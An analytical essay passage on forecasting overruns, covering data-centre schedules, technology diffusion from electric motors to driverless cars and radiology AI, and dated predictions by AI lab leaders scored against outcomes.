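The table compares announced dates with later results for six American sites. Their size is usually measured by power capacity, and 1,000 megawatts (MW), or one gigawatt (GW), would supply about a million US homes. The entries for Nebius, Core Scientific, Cloudburst and New Mexico come from *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data-centre forecasts based on satellite images and official filings. The other two come from index.vn's *Billions cannot buy time*, which reports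 spring 2026 estimates from SynMax, another firm that monitors building sites by satellite.

| Site | Announced | Result or later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | 50 MW by September 2025, 100 MW by December | About 25 MW in mid-December 2025, 50 MW in January or February 2026 |
| Core Scientific, Denton (Texas) and other sites | 250 MW by the end of 2025 | Several Denton buildings still without cooling equipment in late October 2025 |
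| Cloudburst, San Marcos, Texas | 50 MW by the third quarter of 2026 | Shell of the building not started by June 2026 |
| Vantage, Shackelford County, Texas (for OpenAI) | First building in the second half of 2026 | December 2027 at an average pace |
| STACK and Oracle, New Mexico (for OpenAI) | In operation by the end of 2026 | 2029 |
| Abilene, Texas (for OpenAI) | 2026 | On schedule in spring 2026 |

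At the New Jersey site, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months, although it had never built a data centre in the United States. It took ten or eleven months, an overrun ratio of about 2.6. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer than putting up the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues still call ten or eleven months very fast for the industry, so the high ratio reflects an overly short forecast rather than slow work.

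The New Mexico project ran into one obstacle after another, mostly because it planned to generate its own electricity:

1. The developers applied to run two gas-fired power plants, each just below the pollution limit that would have brought stricter rules. In December 2025 state officials found both applications incomplete, because the plants could exceed the limit.
2. In March 2026 the state postponed its decision to July and ordered a public hearing, after receiving about 7,155 comments.
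3. In April Oracle replaced the gas turbines with fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas from a new pipeline.
4. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route.

Each solution depended on another approval, much as the components in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' simulation depend on one another. Forecasts for the site differ. In June Oracle still expected to deliver in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated in September, projects that the site will hold the equivalent of about five million Nvidia H100 chips by the last quarter of 2028. Oracle warned its partners in September that power might arrive late but kept its schedule, according to 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, a Korean summary of *Financial Times*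 reporting.

Delays have continued through the second half of 2026. In August, a problem with the utility forced OpenAI to postpone a $20 billion data centre in Georgia (Skibell, 2026, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*). In November, EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule* (2026) reported that another Texas site could be delayed by weeks or months.

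### How much data-centre capacity is late

Named sites are a biased sample, because journalists and analysts write more about the ones in trouble. Estimates for the whole industry vary widely. *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026), a white paper announced in Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), compares new capacity with expectations in four markets. The share of expected capacity that was delivered ranges from 38 percent in Asia and the Pacific to 70 percent in one set of European figures.

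Those percentages are weak evidence that projects ran late. The Asian figure divides the capacity added in 2024 by the yearly average of a forecast running to 2030, although growth might well be slower in the early years. The North American figure, 58 percent, divides completed capacity by construction activity, which may include projects that builders never intended to finish that year. A second European figure, 52 percent, compares nine months of deliveries with a forecast for new supply in 2024. The commodities broker Marex funded the research.

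Sightline Climate, a research firm, was the source of a widely repeated claim that half of the US data-centre capacity due in 2026 would be late or cancelled. It counted about 12 GW due that year, of which only 5 GW was under construction. A typical data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so a site without construction early in the year was unlikely to open by December. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW. They also argue that Sightline's list gives too much weight to speculative projects that were never going to open in 2026. Their own forecast of capacity at the end of the year had changed by only 1 to 5 percent in six months. They have a commercial interest in the argument because their firm, SemiAnalysis, produces estimates that compete with those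 they criticise.

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* comes closest to a scored test of data center forecasts. In September 2025, an industry database listed 168 projects, with 11 GW of capacity, that were due by the end of June 2026, less than ten months away. Only 5.5 GW opened on time. SynMax considered the dates for twelve of the projects too early to be physically possible, and eleven of the twelve missed their dates, by an average of 282 days. SynMax sells data center forecasts and chose the test itself.

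However, roughly 10 GW of new capacity did open by June, because projects missing from the September list supplied another 5.3 GW. Someone who believed every announced date would have been wrong about half of the listed capacity but nearly right about the total. The same could happen with AI agents if the products companies announce arrive late and unlisted ones arrive instead, so a record of named products can't by itself show that total adoption is late.

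### Why data centres run late

Ansar and colleagues blame shortages of equipment, skilled workers and above all grid connections. In the United States between 2018 and 2023, power stations and storage sites took more than four years on average to go from requesting a connection to operating. A company can build a data centre in 18 to 24 months, then have it sit idle waiting for power. Large transformers, which once took weeks to obtain, now take two to three years.

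These shortages explain why data centres take a long time, but not why they take longer than forecast. A developer who knows about a four-year queue can put four years in the schedule. Ansar therefore sees biased estimates as the root cause, according to Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom*. He has a commercial interest in that view, because he co-founded a company that sells software for correcting schedules. The SemiAnalysis examples partly support him, because the least experienced companies often announced the most ambitious dates. But the delays in New Mexico came largely from officials and local opponents, whose decisions are hard to put in a schedule.

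Some announcements were probably never honest forecasts. Ansar and colleagues suggest that companies exaggerate their plans to discourage rivals, reassure investors or win government incentives. Developers also file several grid connection requests for a single project, because a place in the queue is cheap. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. Data centres accounted for over 87 percent of that. Treating such requests as forecasts would make the industry look far more optimistic than it is.

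Measured build times also depend on the starting point. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, while Knuhtsen and colleagues say that the time from buying land to delivery can exceed four years. Both can be true because a developer may own a site for years before building on it. Build times fell by five months for projects that broke ground, according to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which covers 138 projects. Projects can still finish late, however, if promised schedules shorten faster than build times.

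### Objections to the records

Most records of finished projects leave out cancelled ones. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no final figures for such projects, and a later set of 121 Landmark projects has the same gap, as Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) points out. Cancellation is common, with yearly rates between 13 and 29 percent in one long-running collection of software data.

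If organisations cancel 20 of every 100 projects, half of the original 100 will have delivered only when 50 of the 80 survivors have, which is later than the survivors' median date. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that including cancelled projects would make the record worse. They are clearly right about dates, since a cancelled project never delivers. The effect on cost could go either way, because a project that stops early may have spent less than its budget.

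Firms also chose whether to take part in the 2022 study, and only 29 of the 367 that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached shared data. They argue that willing firms probably manage projects better than others, so the true record may be worse. They could check for this bias because about half of their projects came from US agencies through freedom-of-information requests, which did not depend on an agency's goodwill. The tails of the two groups did not differ significantly, though the government figures still depend on how accurately agencies reported their own results.

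A researcher can make an overrun look larger by measuring it from an early, low estimate. Peter Love, a construction researcher, and his co-authors have raised this objection to Flyvbjerg's figures for transport. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* concedes that when a project has a large overrun, its design has almost always changed since planners first costed it, but argues that a final cost above the approved budget is still an overrun, even if the owner gets a better building.

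The starting point affects the result. The Hong Kong road schedules, for example, needed far less extra time once construction was ready to begin than at the earliest planning stage. A poor choice of starting point can be very misleading. Some public estimates had the Cloudburst site delivering 1,200 MW by 2026, though the company had promised only 50 MW. The 2022 IT study avoids the worst of this problem by using the final business case, the estimate managers used when they decided to go ahead. For AI agents, the equivalent precaution is to compare a forecast only with past forecasts made at a similar stage.

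The best-known statistics on IT failure, from the CHAOS reports of the Standish Group, a consultancy, are the least reliable. Little cites them for the claim that only 20 percent of software projects finish on time. An early edition reported an average time overrun of 222 percent, and the 2000 edition reported 63 percent. Budzier and Flyvbjerg's review lists three main criticisms: the sample leaned towards failures, outsiders could not see how Standish collected its data, and its categories of success were biased. The averages also included only projects that overran, so projects that finished early did not lower them. The better studies still find typical delays of 20 to 25 percent.

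Another limitation of the 2022 study is that all its projects had finished by 2014. Flyvbjerg and colleagues could not separate projects planned entirely in advance from those that used agile methods, in which a team releases software in small steps and revises the plan as it goes. An agile team may have a useful first version running long before the project officially ends, so the same project can count as early or late depending on which release the researcher treats as the finish.

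## How long earlier technologies took to spread, including driverless cars and AI in radiology

A project record ends when the new system starts operating. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and people after it is available, begins at about that point and can take decades. The standard example is the electric motor, largely because the economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that computers were following the same path.

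### Electric motors in factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and American manufacturers probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). By 1889 they had a little over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, about a quarter of one percent of the power driving their machines. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the electric share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Motors therefore took 36 years to reach half of factory power, then gained almost 30 percentage points in the next ten.

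Many technologies spread along an S-shaped curve like this one, with a slow start, a fast middle and a slow finish. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

share at time t = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here K is the final share, b sets the speed and a sets the timing. If K is 100 percent, the curve through the 1919 and 1929 figures has a b of about 0.14 a year and passes 10 percent in 1903. Defining routine use as a tenth of factory power instead of half would therefore make its date 16 years earlier. The fit is rough at the start, since the curve gives 1.5 percent for 1889, about six times the real share.

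The gains in productivity came later than the motors, because of how factories distributed power. A steam-powered factory usually had one engine, which turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafting turned all day, however few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. Devine describes three ways in which manufacturers then brought in electricity:

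1. They replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. They divided the machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft.
3. They gave every machine its own motor.

Replacing a factory's steam engine with a large electric motor changed almost nothing on the factory floor. Putting a motor on each machine made the overhead shafts unnecessary, so firms could build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without shutting down the others. But owners had little reason to scrap old factories that still worked, and David and Wright give this as a main cause of slow adoption before the 1920s.

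Many firms built new plants in the 1920s. For about three decades before then, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

The end of mass immigration from Europe and a rise in industrial wages, which grew 50 to 70 percent faster than prices in a decade, gave firms a reason besides electricity to reorganise. Part of the earlier delay came from the technology itself. Before 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower, and the price of electricity did not fall substantially until after 1914. Steam remained cheaper for large plants in the 1890s, so a mill owner who kept a steam engine in 1895 may have made the right financial decision.

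Electrification says nothing about forecasting errors, but it does supply a long lag for the reference class.

### Adoption lags across countries

People cite electrification partly because it was slow, so a forecaster needs a wider sample. The economist Diego Comin and his co-authors have built one, using the shape of each country's usage curve to estimate adoption lags (the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country). If two countries have similar curves but one runs 20 years behind, the technology arrived there about 20 years later. A curve with the same timing that stays lower means the country uses the technology less intensively.

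In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average adoption lag of 47 years. Comin and Mestieri (2017) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* In the latest update, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years. Some of their estimates are below.

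| Technology | Starting date used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954, first silicon cell | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973, a General Motors prototype | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001, public launch in Japan | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009, commercial launch in Norway | 2 |

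All three studies find that newer technologies arrive sooner. Fink and colleagues say the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure looks mislabelled, because the only two post-2000 technologies in their table have lags of 7 and 2 years, and the technologies invented since 1950 average about 17 years.

Some of the fall in lags comes from how the researchers measured them. They measured the lag for electric cars from a prototype, but the lag for 4G from a finished commercial service, which leaves out the years of development. For mobile networks, they counted everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. The 4G data also end in 2023, too early to show a lag of 20 years. Still, lags were shortening long before mobile phones. Among technologies invented before 1990, the lag fell by about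 0.9 percent for each later year of invention.

The averages also include many poor countries, so they overstate the lag in the countries where AI labs sell most of their products. Fink and colleagues' fitted trend for advanced economies implies a lag of about 26 years for a technology invented in 1880 and 13 years for one invented in 1980. Extending that trend to 2022, when ChatGPT was released, gives about ten years. Extending the trend for developing economies in the same way gives eight years, but new technologies do not normally reach poor countries first, so neither extrapolation is very reliable.

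A technology's arrival is an early stage of its deployment. Electricity reached American factories within a year of going on sale, but took another 36 years to supply half their power. Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed in when technologies arrived but widened in how intensively they were used. The date AI arrives may also be a poor guide to how much people use it.

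### Generative AI, the PC and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that generative AI had spread faster than either the PC or the internet, counting use at home as well as at work. They surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, using questions modelled on a 1984 government survey of computer use. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, 25 percent of workers used a computer for their job. In 2024, two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 27 percent used generative AI for theirs.

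The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimates that 45 percent of adults used generative AI in late 2024, compared with nearly 40 percent in the working paper. It also finds that adoption at work was faster than for the PC, whereas the working paper found that the two were equally fast. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that overall use had reached 54.6 percent by the following year.

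The share of working hours in which people used AI is much smaller, at 1 to 5 percent in the 2024 surveys. Most people who used AI at work did not use it every day, and two-thirds used it for less than an hour on the days they did. Someone who uses AI for half an hour on three days of a 40-hour week counts as a user but uses it for under 4 percent of the week. If 27 percent of workers did that, they would be using AI for about 1 percent of all working hours.

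| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours assisted by it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved, by workers' own estimate | 1.6% | 2.2% |

These figures come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the same survey. Hours of AI-assisted work grew by about half and the number of users by about two-fifths, so the average user relied on AI more. If users work average hours, AI now assists about 16 percent of their working time, or six and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

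Use of generative AI is also broad but patchy. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in 80 percent of occupations and for 40 percent of job tasks, at least one worker in five used it, though in most of those occupations and tasks fewer than half did. Some people used it for many more tasks than others who did similar work.

The 1984 survey asked only whether people used a computer, so we don't know whether AI is ahead of the PC in hours of use. PCs were also expensive, while anyone with a browser can try ChatGPT for free, so PC buyers had probably committed to more use. On the other hand, the 1984 question covered every kind of computer, and firms had been using computers for decades before IBM's PC, which gave the older technology a head start. User counts are the right comparison for forecasting access to AI, but hours are more relevant for forecasting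 how much work AI does, and by that measure its spread is still at an early stage.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest precedent for AI agents, and companies made promises about them with specific dates, which makes those promises easy to check now.

| Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012: ordinary people will be able to ride in driverless cars within five years | 2017 | Its successor Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
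| Ford, August 2016: a mass-produced car without a steering wheel, for ride services | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the developer they backed, in October 2022 |
| General Motors, November 2017: a robotaxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in December 2024 |
| Waymo, March 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | About 57,000 trips a day in February 2026 |
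| Tesla, April 2019: more than a million robotaxis | 2020 | A small paid service in Austin from June 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

Google's promise has an overrun ratio of about 1.6 if a service in one metropolitan area counts as success. GM's promise has a ratio of about 2.2, and Ford's and Tesla's promises have no final ratio. The promises in the table are well-known failures from companies that were competing for investors and engineers, so they cannot show how wrong the average expert was. In 2016 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said that driverless cars might reach some places in three years and others in thirty, and that forecast has held up well.

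Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas in February 2026. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Uber, by comparison, handled about 30 million trips a day worldwide in 2024.

Until 2020, the main obstacle to the spread of driverless cars was that the technology was not ready. No company offered driverless rides to the general public, so customers had nothing to adopt. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the Second Thoughts site, contrasts Waymo with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human chess player after only hours of play against itself. Waymo had to test each improvement on real roads. Some faults appeared only there, as when its cars crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another.

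After 2020 it is harder to separate delays caused by slow deployment from those caused by immature technology. Waymo had a working service and expanded it one city at a time, as it mapped streets, bought cars and obtained permits. But its cars could not yet handle every road or season, and Waymo did not offer the public freeway rides until November 2025. Public reluctance seems to have caused little of the delay, and a forecaster who blamed all of it on that reluctance would misjudge what happens when the technology improves.

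### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, a period that ended in late 2026.

By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 900 AI devices for radiology, about three-quarters of all the medical AI devices on its list. Use of AI grew more slowly than the number of products. In a 2024 survey by the European Society of Radiology, 48 percent of respondents used AI, up from 20 percent in 2018. Only 572 members answered, and they were probably more interested in AI than members who didn't answer.

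Radiologists' jobs did not disappear. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic employed about 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Mayo is one hospital group and cannot represent the whole country, but the number of training places bears directly on Hinton's advice. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

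His forecast combined a claim about ability with a claim about jobs. Most authorised tools look for a particular finding, such as a bleed or a lung nodule, and a tool that finds nodules cannot replace someone who has to notice everything else in the scan. In that respect, the technology lagged behind his forecast. Radiologists were also slow to adopt the narrow tools, and about half of those surveyed still used none years after the first approvals.

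A tool can also pass its tests and then fail in practice, so technology that isn't ready can look like slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, give the example of a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. A hospital that hesitated to buy it was being cautious, but the records of approved products cannot distinguish this kind of caution from inertia.

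### The "normal technology" argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made such delays the basis of a general argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, over decades. Their reason is that AI has to pass through several stages, and each has its own speed limit. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at the World Bank, illustrated the stages with software:

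1. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models.
2. A company turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor.
3. Early adopters use the product, for example to make simple apps.
4. People and organisations adapt to it, perhaps until most software is made to suit a single user.

A high test score mainly affects the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge, and practising law takes skills that are much harder to test. Users then have to learn what they can trust a product to do. Adaptation can be the slowest stage, because it may require many organisations to change together, or a change in the law. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology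 despite the obvious drawbacks.

The central claim is that better models will not remove these limits. The claim therefore differs from ordinary scepticism about AI, and a disappointing new model is not evidence for it. Narayanan and Kapoor objected when the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 won them new supporters.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best recent evidence comes from programmers, who adopted AI early and face few regulations. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more software releases. They explain the difference by arguing that AI has mainly sped up building software, rather than deciding what to build or checking and taking responsibility for the result.

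Suppose AI made coding eight times faster but did not change the time spent on deciding and checking. Releases would rise by 30 percent if coding had originally taken about 26 percent of the time for each release. That share is consistent with earlier studies, in which developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time on coding. With the same share, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 36 percent. The estimate is crude because developers who produce eight times as much code do not necessarily finish each feature in an eighth of the time. It also assumes that AI never speeds up deciding and checking, which the critics dispute.

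### Replies and responses

A common reply is that AI can spread faster because it is software. A factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild, but a company can release a new model overnight to hundreds of millions of people on devices they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this removes one barrier and probably makes diffusion slightly faster, but they argue that people who have access to a model don't necessarily use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day.

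Later evidence from that example supports the critics, however. OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that chose the right model automatically, and the use of reasoning models rose dramatically without users learning anything new or reorganising their work. Some of what looks like slow human adaptation may therefore be bad design that a company can fix quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the claim that ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months proved rapid diffusion. The chart behind the claim compared ChatGPT with services such as Netflix, which charged for subscriptions from the start, and two months is too short for people to change how they work. They add that ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million users. But growth continued, and OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly users in December 2024.

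A more serious reply is that AI can do part of the work of installing AI. *Lab vs. Life* says that earlier technologies forced people to restructure jobs around them, whereas a capable enough AI might adapt itself to the job as it stands. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory, an AI agent can already write the code that connects it to a company's old systems, and it might also read the manuals and draft the new procedures.

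Deploying AI in firms still takes many people. *AI Deployment and Productivity* (Nomura and Tatsumi, 2026) describes firms that ran successful trials and then struggled to scale them up. The firms had to link AI to old computer systems, meet security rules, and redesign approvals and human oversight. AI companies now send their own engineers to customers, as OpenAI has done with the tractor maker John Deere. Nomura and Tatsumi expect the cost to fall as firms turn this experience into reusable procedures, which would also make it easier for AI to take over the deployment work. They propose this mechanism without measuring it, and Tatsumi works for Accenture, a consultancy that sells such services.

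Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that connecting systems was never the hardest part, because someone still has to decide what the organisation wants and answer for mistakes. They think these tasks are hard to automate for reasons other than a lack of AI ability, and they expect people to move on to harder decisions as AI takes over routine ones. This is plausible where the law makes a named person liable, as in medicine, but less convincing for work that nobody has to sign off.

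Competition could also spread AI where existing organisations are reluctant to adopt it. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies willing to ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, might adopt AI first and displace others. Electrification gives this some support, because the large gains came from new factories rather than from motors in old ones. New factories took decades to become common, but a software company needs much less capital than a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that liability, safety rules and customers' fear of unreliable products will restrain such firms too, and they recommend that governments strengthen these restraints. If governments ignore that recommendation, AI could spread faster than Narayanan and Kapoor predict, even if they are right about the barriers.

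The deepest disagreement is about whether AI will soon improve itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and make today's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits outside the technology would remain, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such a loop occurs. When asked in 2025 what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much the same. They decline to give dated scenarios for later years, so little else in their argument can be scored.

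## Dated forecasts about AI agents, scored against what happened

Forecasts about AI agents are more direct evidence about those agents than electric motors, railways and IT systems are, and some of these forecasts have now reached their dates.

### What lab leaders predicted

The table covers dated forecasts by the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic about agents, automated coding or automated research. It leaves out undated claims, such as the one by Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that agents would soon unleash a "digital labor revolution".

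| Forecast | Due | Result | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, January 2025: the first agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | True of coding by the deadline, but not of most other work | Depends on the threshold |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code | June to September 2025 | About half of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | 1.6 to more than 3, depending on whose code counts |
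| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | True of some engineers, not of whole companies | No final ratio |
| Altman, October 2025: an intern-level AI research assistant is plausible | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements | 1.0 |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will do anything a person can do on a computer | 2027 to 2029 | Not yet due | None |
| Altman, October 2025: a true AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due | None |

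Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'". The words "may" and "first" made this forecast hard to get wrong, and programmers were using coding agents by the end of the year. He also expected agents to "materially change" what companies produce. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, more specifically expected ChatGPT to start doing errands in 2025, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

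Weil's forecast was more clearly wrong. Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* found that nothing comparable to the coding agents had appeared for other kinds of work. In one case, ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had released in July 2025, spent fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

Agents started more than 40 percent of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). If that counts as joining the workforce, Altman's forecast came true within 20 months instead of 12, a ratio of at most 1.7.

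It is less clear whether agents have materially changed companies' output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output rose less because people still had to review the code. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

### Ninety percent of whose code?

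Amodei made his best-known forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" and said it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months (CFR, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He did not specify whose code he meant. He said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and judge whether its design was secure.

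Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025, gave him the benefit of the doubt by considering only Anthropic. It estimated that AI had written about half of the code that Anthropic's engineers had merged into the company's shared codebase. The share was around 90 percent on a minority of teams, and it was closer to 90 than to 50 percent across the whole company if one counted all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away.

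Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic launched Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given figures of 90 percent or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure is conservative because the company cannot trace the origin of every line, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

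Individual engineers stopped writing code themselves sooner. Nolan (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had not written any code himself for more than two months (*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*).

Other companies are further behind, though how far depends on the measure. Google said AI generated 75 percent of its new code in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). In a developer survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, the figure was 47 percent (Cross, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, 2026). The average at more than 400 companies was 51.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, up from 27.4 percent a quarter earlier (DX, *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, 2026).

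The real share probably didn't nearly double in three months. DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, relied on developers' own estimates, and it thinks these estimates reflect how often people hand work to AI more than how much code the AI writes. The level of the share is also uncertain. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that used a trained model to detect AI-written code on GitHub. The study found that the share in the United States was already nearly 30 percent in late 2024.

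Redwood Research takes 4.5 months, the middle of Amodei's range, as his central forecast. The overrun ratio then depends on which code counts.

| Code counted | Progress towards 90% | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Close to 90% after about 7 months | About 1.6 |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Over 80% after 14 months | Probably about 3 or more |
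| Code across the industry | About half after 15 months | More than 3.3, and still rising |

Some of the error may not have been an honest mistake. In October 2025 Amodei told Benioff that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but a moment later said it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research points out that he had an incentive to make AI progress look fast, but also that people often misquote him, for example by turning "we may be" into a firm prediction that AI would write all code within a year.

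A single miss shows less when the forecast was hedged like this. If Amodei's median was 4.5 months, he saw about a 65 percent chance of reaching the 90 percent mark by month six, so he should have expected to miss that date about one time in three.

### A deadline that OpenAI says it met

In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached the first goal. OpenAI defines a research intern there as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

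OpenAI's evidence comes from its own staff. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, it had used less agent work than human work. Agents had also become more successful at the tasks researchers gave them. However, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

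Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had judged the result by its own metrics. The overrun ratio of 1.0 is still informative because the forecast was about internal use. A lab building a system for its own researchers doesn't have to wait for customers, regulators or another firm's IT department. Such waits caused much of the delay in the records of finished projects and in the spread of earlier technologies.

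### Which forecasts people remember

Most of the statements by Altman and Amodei are famous because critics kept citing them. Their successful forecasts get less attention. At the same event in March 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic's models might that year reach the company's third safety level, at which a model could seriously help an unskilled person make a biological weapon. Anthropic moved to that level in 2025, but few people quote the forecast. Companies also announce the targets they meet, which can bias the sample the other way. A handful of well-known statements therefore cannot show how often lab leaders are wrong, or by how much.

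The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has published about ten predictions a year since 2018 and graded each one twelve months later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Most misses were wrong about timing more than direction. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. The report graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

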